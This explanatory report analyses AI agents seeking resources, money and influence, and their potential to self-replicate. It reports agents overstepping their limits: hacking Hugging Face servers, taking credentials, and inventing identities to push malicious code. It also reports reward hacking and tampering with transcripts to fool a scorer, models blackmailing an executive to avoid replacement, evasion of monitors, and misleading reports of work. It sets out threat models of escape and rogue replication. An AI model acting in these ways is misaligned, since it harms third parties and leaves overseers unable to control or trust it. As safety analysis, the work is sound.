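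Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up in those discussions as a solved one.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible began leaving messages for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used the server to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR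 understands that OpenAI ran no such check, which means the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. Some agents tried to find records there of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. After one found a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join, and about 700 eventually took part.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator control of a group of connected machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected other people's login credentials, reached the open internet and took over an unrelated customer's cloud sandbox, which they used as a base for the attack.

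Some agents also gained influence over others. One with an unusually large budget appointed itself coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. Agents also persuaded other agents to run experiments that would ruin their own chances of passing. One agent tried to delay such an experiment, but decided to go ahead after receiving a message urging it to honour its commitment because the result would help hundreds of others.

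### Resource-seeking or reward hacking?

OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking, in which agents cheated by looking for the solutions online. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. METR had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, giving each one every label that applied.

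| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two accounts overlap, since most agents sought both the scorer and the solutions. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, but the ranking fits the history of the message board, where agents already had the flags and mostly discussed how to get cheats past the scorer.

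The attack was both resource-seeking and reward hacking. The agents were trying to get a passing score by illegitimate means, and they sought access to Hugging Face because it might help them do so. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks for the same reason, as a means to its goal. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. One agent, however, saw that the activity was malicious and decided not to take part.

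We can better test whether agents want access for its own sake by looking at what they do when it turns out to be useless. The self-appointed coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as an agent would if it wanted access only as a means. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, and a large share of the other agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, so there was little time to see whether any of them would have kept what they had. Two thirds of the sample also wanted infrastructure or credentials in general, which suggests that many were collecting things that might be useful later. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, similarly thought the agent was mapping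 out what it could do and wasn't trying to break things.

The level of instruction depends on the acquisition. ExploitGym's instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail with any other approach, so getting the flag by other means was at level 4. Breaking into an outside company was at least at level 3, and at level 4 if "only" covered everything an agent might do to pass. The scale also assumes that instructions come from people. A quarter of the sampled agents joined partly because another agent had assigned them to. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so these agents may have treated the assignments as orders, in which case the attack could have looked like level 1 to them.

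### Where the agents learned it

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the behaviour had been growing there for some time. On 8 May, an agent was accidentally given an impossible task, to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. By the end of the month, agents had reached the internet without authorisation, and some had used credentials that strangers had accidentally published.

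Training sometimes rewarded such steps. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and got a positive reward. OpenAI found that probing of this kind became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

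This is good evidence that resource-seeking comes from training. A developer has now seen a habit of getting extra access grow where training rewarded it, and the habit carried over from spreadsheets and websites to a hacking test.

The same records give less reason to think engineers can easily repair the fault. Agents took administrator control of the package server in late June, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI removed the credential the agents had shared, blocked the weak points it knew about, switched to a fresh copy of the server and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and a different flaw that let them reach the internet. The repairs to the sandbox had not changed the models, which had learned to look for such gaps.

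METR's investigation had several limitations. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in its report. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the findings from May to early July are OpenAI's alone. OpenAI had locked down the internal model, so METR couldn't run it. Most transcripts were very long, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR therefore worries that its account of the agents' motives may be too charitable.

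### False identities on the open internet

It happened again two weeks later, on a smaller scale and with a model from another company. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running seven of them on security challenges in simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

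| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently to help with the challenge. A person had to approve the change, so the agent looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

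This is the best available example of an agent seeking influence. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but AISI says the agent's instructions did not rule out social engineering, because such a rule hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. That makes the case level 3. The attempt failed, so it is evidence of what the agent was willing to do, but not of how much influence such an agent can gain.

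In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope, which may have encouraged it to do so. But some agents did the same with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". AISI's runs support the second view, because all three conditions recurred within weeks in a different organisation's tests. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with directions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

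That cooperation also makes the percentages in the table harder to interpret. If what one agent left behind set off misbehaviour in later runs, the nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent, and the true rate for a fresh agent could be well below 21%. The 44 clean runs don't prove much about the other five models either. Even if all five misbehaved at the same rate, that rate could be as high as 6.6% and still produce no cases in 44 runs about one time in 20.

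### What controlled tests add

Incidents like these happen once, in uncontrolled conditions. In a controlled test, researchers can put many models in the same situation and change one thing at a time, though the setting is usually invented.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to test for this. They wanted to know whether models trained directly by reinforcement learning pursue unrequested intermediate goals more than models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. In one of their first results, a model told to make money began trying to copy itself. Making money was at level 1, since someone had asked for it, but the copying was at level 3. The test's weakness is that it scores what models write about a described situation, and a model can easily write a plan to copy itself without meeting any of the obstacles that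 would stop it in practice.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) came closer to testing behaviour by putting 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had suggested blackmail, which is a way of gaining influence.

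The researchers then varied the two pressures on the models, a threat of replacement and a conflict between the company's plans and the goal in the model's instructions. Either alone could lead to blackmail. When they removed both, blackmail disappeared in almost all the models. Adding an explicit instruction against such behaviour, which moves the case to level 4, made blackmail much less common but didn't end it.

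These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary office work, because the researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail the obvious way out and left the models few alternatives. The rates do show that pressure in a prompt strongly affects what models do. They also fit the incidents of 2026, in which an apparently impossible task seems to have had much the same effect as the threat, since every permitted option led to failure.

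After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's engineers measured how often agents taking ExploitGym broke into systems outside their task. The original tests had used a short, generic prompt. In preliminary experiments, replacing it with the harness and instructions that customers get, which tell agents to stay within bounds, could reduce the rate of break-ins by more than 99%.

A drop that large suggests that the models give considerable weight to explicit limits, even though they had ignored limits they could have inferred. If so, much level 3 behaviour would stop once someone stated the limit, which would make the same behaviour level 4. But the experiment changed both the harness and the instructions, so it's unclear which change caused the drop. OpenAI ran it on its own systems after the attack, when it had already restricted access to the internal model, so the figure may not apply to the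 model that did most of the damage. The original instructions had also contained a limit on how to get the flag, and about 1,200 agents worked hard to get around it.

### The cases by level of instruction

| Case | What agents gained or tried to gain | Level | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Compute, possibly money | 3 | Weak: one team's short account, cause untested |
| OpenAI's training runs, May 2026 | Internet access, other people's credentials | 3 | Moderate: the developer's review of its own records |
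| Hugging Face attack | Servers, credentials, private code, influence over other agents | 4 for the flags, 3 or 4 for the break-in | Strong on what happened, moderate on motives |
| AISI's live-internet runs | Influence over a software maintainer (failed) | 3 | Strong on what happened, weak on what the agent believed |
| InstrumentalEval | Copies of itself, on paper | 3, in pursuit of a level 1 goal | Weak: written answers only |
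| *Agentic Misalignment* | Influence through blackmail, in a simulation | 3, or 4 with the added ban | Strong for the scenario, weak for ordinary use |

Most of the cases are at level 3, where the instructions didn't mention what the agent did. This is partly because few people think to forbid inventing colleagues or mining cryptocurrency before an agent has done so.

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Cheating alone doesn't belong in the table, because an agent that copies an answer from a file it was allowed to open improves its score without gaining any resources.

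### Whether the agents thought it was real

An agent that believes it is in a test may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt. Anthropic found the first pattern in 2025 when it had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the blackmail scenario was a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. If other models react the same way, tests they can recognise will make them look safer than they are.

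AISI's case could be an example of the second pattern. According to its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Mythos 5 had been given a simulated network to attack, and it may have taken the maintainer for part of the simulation. If so, the case is less evidence of a willingness to deceive people than of poor judgement about where a simulation ends, though the maintainer would have been no safer.

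The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a benchmark, since they thought about little except its scorer. Knowing this made them careful about what the scorer might detect but did little to restrain them elsewhere. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to tamper with their transcripts, it was to fool a program. An agent like that might behave very differently in a job with no score, or it might keep looking for a score.

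### The runs in which nothing happened

Only AISI gives enough information to calculate how often its agents misbehaved. The ROME team doesn't say how many episodes involved mining or how many didn't. OpenAI says only that it launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. If it launched 50,000, the figures are 2.4% and 1.4%.

Very few agents took part in the attack overall, but participation was much higher among those in contact with each other. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. A developer that tested agents one at a time could find that they almost never behave this way and still be unprepared for what they would do together.

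All three incidents came from training or testing, where developers set unusually hard tasks, allow long runs and often switch safeguards off. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside such settings. People who use coding agents at work mostly give them achievable tasks and can tell them to stop. Their agents probably take resources much less often per job, but they do far more jobs, and hardly anyone reviews the records.

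How these cases were discovered is another reason for caution. A firewall detected ROME's activity, OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of the package server because of an outage in early July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its network. In each case the agents did something conspicuous enough to trip an alarm built for other purposes. An agent that ran a few extra processes on a machine it was already using, or exaggerated its needs to get a bigger budget, would not have set off any of these alarms.

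## Could an agent obtain and keep money, compute and influence on its own?

ROME diverted processors to mining, but nothing suggests that it could have spent the coins. Taking a resource is much easier than living on it. To keep going without an owner's support, an agent would need:

- an income that covers its costs;
- a place to run, meaning servers that it owns, rents or has taken over;
- a model, either as a copy of the weights or through paid access that the developer can cut off;
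- enough time to arrange all this before someone shuts it down.

Most of the evidence on earning comes from agents that people told to make money (level 1 on the scale of instruction), so it is evidence only of their ability to earn it.

### A vending machine in simulation

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The agent found suppliers by web search, ordered by email, set prices, and directed a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined how much customers bought. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

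Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, and o3-mini with $907. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844. Four of the nine models ended on average with less than they started with. Even the good results consisted largely of unsold stock, which an agent can't use to pay for a server. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models finished with more than $500 in cash.

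Runs usually failed over something trivial, such as an agent assuming that an order had arrived on the morning of the delivery date when it came later in the day. The restocking failed, and instead of checking again, the agent tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier who had delivered, eventually giving one second's notice of legal action. Backlund and Petersson doubt that a lack of memory caused the failures, because the better models typically kept selling for weeks after their memory had filled up.

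Newer models rarely collapse like this. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* comes from the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, and covers a full simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A copy of the leaderboard from September 2026 has these average final balances:

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
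| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best of these.

The remaining problems involve conduct more than confusion. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, even though it had noted at one point that price-fixing might be illegal. Such tactics can raise profits in a simulation, where no supplier sues and no bank closes the account, but they would make a real business easier to find and shut down.

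### Real shops and real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a real-world version of the test in 2025, called Project Vend, in which a Claude model managed an office shop. The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Staff talked it into giving discounts, which it later agreed to abolish but brought back within days. At one point it also claimed that it would deliver orders in person.

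For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave the agent better tools, including an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weekly losses largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

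The business still relied on people, who approved every purchase, stocked the shelves and stepped in when the agents were about to break the law, for example by hiring a guard for less than the minimum wage. The gains also depended on friendly customers. When Wall Street Journal journalists took over as testers, the agents started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism describes these purchases as driving the venture into financial ruin.

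A larger trial began in April 2026, when Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent built on Claude models, $100,000 and a corporate card to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and the budget had shrunk to just over $60,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna's use of the model had cost about $20,000, about as much as the shop's total sales. Luna priced a book that normally sells for $25 at $48. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna also lost track of its own attendance policy while an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts.

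The true loss is probably greater than the missing $40,000. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. Rent and model use would account for almost all of the $60,000 the shop could have spent, leaving next to nothing for stock and wages, so the lab is presumably paying some of the costs itself. The lab also signed the lease and formally employs the staff, which an agent without a company behind it could not do.

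Unlike Luna, which knew what kind of business to open, the AI systems in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* come up with their own business ideas and try to earn real money from them. Eight of the ventures on its page, including a maker of funeral programmes and a translation service, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. None was close to earning enough to pay for the model that ran it, though these eight may not be typical, and a business that loses $100 in its first weeks isn't necessarily a failure.

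### What one copy has to earn

Suppose it costs c a day to run one copy of an agent, and the copy earns e a day after paying for everything else, such as goods and rent. It can put aside e − c a day. If a second copy costs K to launch, the first has to save for

T = K / (e − c)

days. When e is below c there is nothing to save, and the agent runs out of money however clever it is.

Luna's actual model bill was $20,000 over about 150 days, which makes c about $133 a day. If launching another copy requires paying a month's running costs in advance, K is about $4,000.

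Shutdowns raise the bar. If a copy loses its savings when someone stops it, each copy either lasts long enough to become two or leaves nothing behind. The number of copies grows only if more than half of them last T days. With a daily chance of shutdown q, this means

(1 − q)^T > 1/2

| Daily income e | Days to pay for a second copy | Copies multiply only if the daily chance of shutdown is below |
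|---|---|---|
| $133 | Never | Never |
| $173 | 100 | 0.7% |
| $200 | 60 | 1.1% |
| $267 | 30 | 2.3% |
| $400 | 15 | 4.5% |

Luna's sales were $133 a day before it paid for goods, rent or wages, so its e was well below the value in the first row. The second row shows what the strong human strategy in Vending-Bench 2 would make per day. GPT-6 Astra's simulated balance amounts to at most $43 a day. That would buy six coding tasks a day at the model's maximum effort, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reports cost $7.09 each.

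Luna may be an expensive example, since a simpler business would need less model use than a shop with staff, cameras and suppliers to manage. The cost is also likely to fall. If it drops fourfold in a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate, c falls to $33 and K to $1,000. A copy would then need to earn $67 a day, instead of $267, to pay for a second copy in 30 days. But if thousands of firms can run the same model at the same lower price, competition will eliminate most of what an agent can earn from ordinary work.

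An agent could also break the law. Using stolen compute, such as the processors ROME used, brings c close to zero, and fraud might bring in much more than selling snacks. But theft and fraud also raise q, because they give victims a reason to look for the agent. A rented server may therefore be worth more than a stolen one if the agent can keep it for a year instead of a week.

### Getting compute and staying on it

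The most systematic test of the other requirements is RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built for AISI in 2025. It divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights from where they are stored, running a copy on new machines, and staying on those machines for a long time. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families, each covering one part of the process.

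The five models tested did not pose a credible threat of copying themselves, but they completed many of the steps that self-copying would require. They could rent cloud servers and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions.

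Ten attempts is generous, because a bank that has refused nine suspicious applications may block the tenth, and a cloud company may notice a failed break-in. The agent also has to use all four abilities in sequence. If it has a 60% chance of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attempt, it gets through all of them only 13% of the time.

Models have improved quickly on these tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put success on its self-replication tasks at under 5% for models from 2023 and over 60% for those from 2025. AISI cautioned that the tasks are simplified and that models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions. That judgement predates the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They gained administrator control of a real company's machines, which is more than most RepliBench tasks require. But the attack doesn't show whether they could have installed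 copies of themselves there and kept them running.

Whether an agent could keep running on its own also depends on which model it uses. The developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers, so an agent built on one would have to steal the weights or keep buying access from the company most likely to want it stopped. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so an agent built on one avoids this problem. Open models are weaker, but the gap is too small to be reassuring. GLM-5.2, from a family of open models, came sixth in Vending-Bench 2, just behind Grok 4.6.

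### Talking people into helping

An agent that can't pass an identity check might persuade someone to pass the check for it. The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI and universities including Oxford. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

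| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The humans competed for cash prizes, and the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for hours. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments outperformed the AI by more than chance would explain. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

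The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the shift produced by the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers with no more than £1 at stake, and the AI tried to persuade them because people had instructed it to.

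The fading is a serious handicap for an agent that wants to change public opinion, but it hardly matters to one that wants a password or a signature on a server contract, because the other person only has to agree once. Getting that person to talk at all would be harder. A bank employee isn't paid to spend a quarter of an hour reading 300-word messages from a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that login and verification systems limit whom an AI can reach. People who guard something also have more reason to be suspicious than survey participants do. In AISI's live-internet runs, Mythos 5 used invented identities to press the maintainer, who still refused.

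### How far self-copying agents could spread

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) combines these pieces into one scenario. In it, a model's weights first leave the developer's control through theft, open release or the model's own actions. Agents running on those weights then earn money, acquire chips and start more copies, which they scatter so that no single shutdown can stop them all. METR looked for a decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale and found none. It calculated, for example, that 5% of what criminals make from fraudulent business emails would come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If each copy's model bill matched Luna's, $200 million would keep about 4,100 copies running.

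Finding no decisive barrier doesn't show that agents would succeed, because several obstacles that each stop some attempts can together keep the daily chance of shutdown too high for copies to multiply. Identity checks look like the most promising obstacle in the tests, since the RepliBench models did badly at them and Luna never had to face them. They probably won't keep stopping agents indefinitely, though. People get past such checks with borrowed or stolen identities, and in OpenAI's training runs agents used credentials that strangers had accidentally published.

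How easily providers can shut down an agent depends on how it gets its model. If it buys access, the developer can stop every copy at once, so making more copies doesn't protect it. If the copies have their own weights, each cloud company has to find and remove the copies on its own machines, and may not know what to look for. Even OpenAI took weeks to notice that its own agents were misusing one of its internal servers.

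Competition from ordinary firms gets less attention than security does, but it may be the strongest of the three. A firm can use the latest model, sign contracts, sue a customer who doesn't pay and buy compute in bulk. A fugitive agent can do none of this and also has to pay for hiding. Time horizons have been doubling every few months, so an agent that keeps copying the same weights will soon be competing with much better models. If it switches to a newer open model, it is no longer copying itself. Such agents would probably struggle to earn more than they cost in legal markets. The remaining option is crime, as in METR's example, where they would compete for victims with human criminals using the same models.

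No agent has yet been shown to cover its costs from its own earnings, even when a company supplied the lease, bank account and staff. But someone who launches an agent to make money, as people have done since 2023, can remove several of the obstacles by passing the identity checks, renting the first server and paying the bills until the income arrives. The agent then has to manage without help only if its owner loses interest or tries to switch it off.

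## How the two dangers could reinforce each other, and the limits developers have set

When an agent works inside an AI laboratory, the laboratory already pays for its servers, so the agent doesn't need to run a shop or pass a bank's identity check. The laboratory also gives it access to the code that trains the next model. If self-improvement and resource-seeking do reinforce each other, they will probably do so first inside a laboratory.

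OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) treats this as a practical risk and describes two ways research agents could lead to severe harm. They could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, or they could gain credentials, model weights or extra compute without authorisation. The forms of corruption that thezvi quotes from the card include altered test results, unsuitable training data and misleading accounts of experiments.

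### Compute inside and outside the laboratory

Compute is an input to AI research, so an agent whose task is to improve AI can always use more of it. An agent that gets better at writing software also gets better at finding ways to obtain compute. How much this matters depends on whether the agent is inside a laboratory or has escaped. Chan and colleagues' lowest estimate is that OpenAI's own capacity could support 2 million automated researchers. That is nearly 500 times the 4,100 or so copies that fugitive agents might keep running on $200 million a year. The two figures count copies differently, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a lot. Fugitive agents could become a serious criminal problem long before they could compete with a laboratory at building better AI.

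Agents inside the laboratory start from a much stronger position. On the same low estimate, an agent that diverted a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity could run 2,000 copies without earning any money. Because most experiments need compute, a research agent's request for more than its work required would look normal. An unnecessary training run on a laboratory's own chips would look like research, unlike ROME's traffic, which set off a firewall because it looked like cryptocurrency mining.

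### Faults that pass from one model to the next

A habit of seeking resources can also spread through the improvement loop. Agents now help write the training data, tests and code used to produce the next model. An agent that has learned to get around restrictions may, without intending to, write training examples that teach the same habit or a test that fails to catch it.

OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a fault has been inherited. The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after internal tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model used outside tools and services without asking permission and wasn't honest about what it had done. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and correct the behaviour with reinforcement learning. It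 released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Citing the card, thezvi notes that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. This resembles GPT-6.1's dishonesty about its actions, but it could come from a shared base model, similar later training, or something unrelated to either.

Whether such faults die out depends on what share of them reviewers catch. Suppose each fault that survives review leads the next model to introduce four similar ones. If reviewers catch 80% of these, 0.8 survive for every one in the previous generation, and after ten generations about a tenth of the original number remain. If reviewers catch only 70%, 1.2 survive for every one, and the number grows about sixfold over ten generations. At 75%, the number stays constant. Faster progress makes a rate below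 75% more likely, because reviewers have less time for each model.

Automatic monitoring can make up for some of the lost time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI introduced software designed to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes. Earlier in the year, its staff had taken weeks to notice that agents were misusing an internal server. Such software should work best against break-ins, which look unusual. Corrupted research is harder to detect because, in OpenAI's words, it "may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm". The harm might appear only after the company had used the research to train or test another model. In some tests, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

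### Whether an AI would want a better successor

The two dangers could reinforce each other even if the AI doesn't want to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that most AIs capable of self-improvement would have good reasons to avoid it. People fear smarter-than-human AI because they can't be sure it will share their goals. An AI with its own goals would have the same problem with its successor, which might replace it and pursue different goals.

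Bostrom expected agents to want to think better and to keep their goals unchanged, and he listed both as instrumental goals. Salib's argument implies that an agent may have to choose between the two if it can't control its successor's goals.

Whether an agent should build a successor depends on what it has to lose. Suppose it could achieve a value of 1 by carrying on as it is, 3 by building a successor that shared its goals, and nothing by building one that didn't. Building a successor is then worthwhile only if the chance of shared goals is above one third. But if the agent expects people to replace it soon anyway, carrying on might be worth only 0.3, and a chance of just over 10% would be enough. Laboratories replace their models every few months, so an agent there may have little reason to protect its position by refusing to build a successor.

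The argument is also weaker when an agent rewrites only its harness, because the model, which determines most of the agent's goals, stays the same.

In assisted improvement, people decide to build the next model, and the agent only has to repair a training script or run an experiment when they ask, so its wishes hardly matter. METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace describes improvement of this kind. Salib's reason for doubting that an AI would start an intelligence explosion on its own initiative does not apply to one that people start.

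If an agent feared its successor, assisted improvement might even become more dangerous. The agent couldn't cancel the project, but it could try to pass its own goals to the next model or secretly sabotage the work. Either would be an example of the corrupted research that OpenAI worries about. So far there is little evidence that agents have such fears. The agents that attacked Hugging Face focused mostly on how an automated scorer would grade them.

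### Whether safety research can keep up

A more hopeful reply is that agents can also speed up AI safety research. The best-known evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents, working as automated alignment researchers, far outperformed two people at finding ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. This task simulates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

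The experiment used a simple measure of success. Let w be the weak supervisor's score, c the score the strong model can reach when it learns from correct answers, and s the score it reaches when it learns from the weak supervisor. The share of the gap closed is

(s − w) / (c − w)

If w were 60% and c were 80%, the agents' result of 97% would correspond to a final score of 79.4%, and the human researchers' 23% to 64.6%.

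Agents can make rapid progress on this problem because a program can score every attempt. In the situation the experiment models, nobody would have the correct answers needed to find c, so nobody could calculate how much of the gap remained. Although the result transferred poorly to production-scale models, it is good evidence that agents can search quickly for a safety technique once people have found a way to score it. Much of the remaining research is finding a score that people can trust.

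Safety work also has to keep pace with new models. Suppose a laboratory produces a model every four months and needs four months to make each one safe. Agents then double the pace of development, so a new model arrives every two months. They also make half of the safety work ten times faster, but the other half, long trials and outside review, takes as long as before. Each model now needs 2.2 months of safety work, so the safety team falls 0.2 months further behind with every model. After ten models it is two months late, which is the time between one model and the next. If a new model arrived every month, the team would fall behind even if agents did their half of the work instantly. Several teams could work in parallel, but each would know less about the models that the others were still testing.

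The agents would also have to be honest about their results. In safety research, an agent that omits a known obstacle from its report could do more harm than one that reports failure, because people might release a model based on that report. OpenAI found an increase in such omissions in GPT-6.2.

### Why OpenAI rated only one GPT-6.2 model "High"

OpenAI rates its models for self-improvement, for cybersecurity, and for biology and chemistry. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes.

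The full framework of April 2025 defines the self-improvement levels more specifically. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months.

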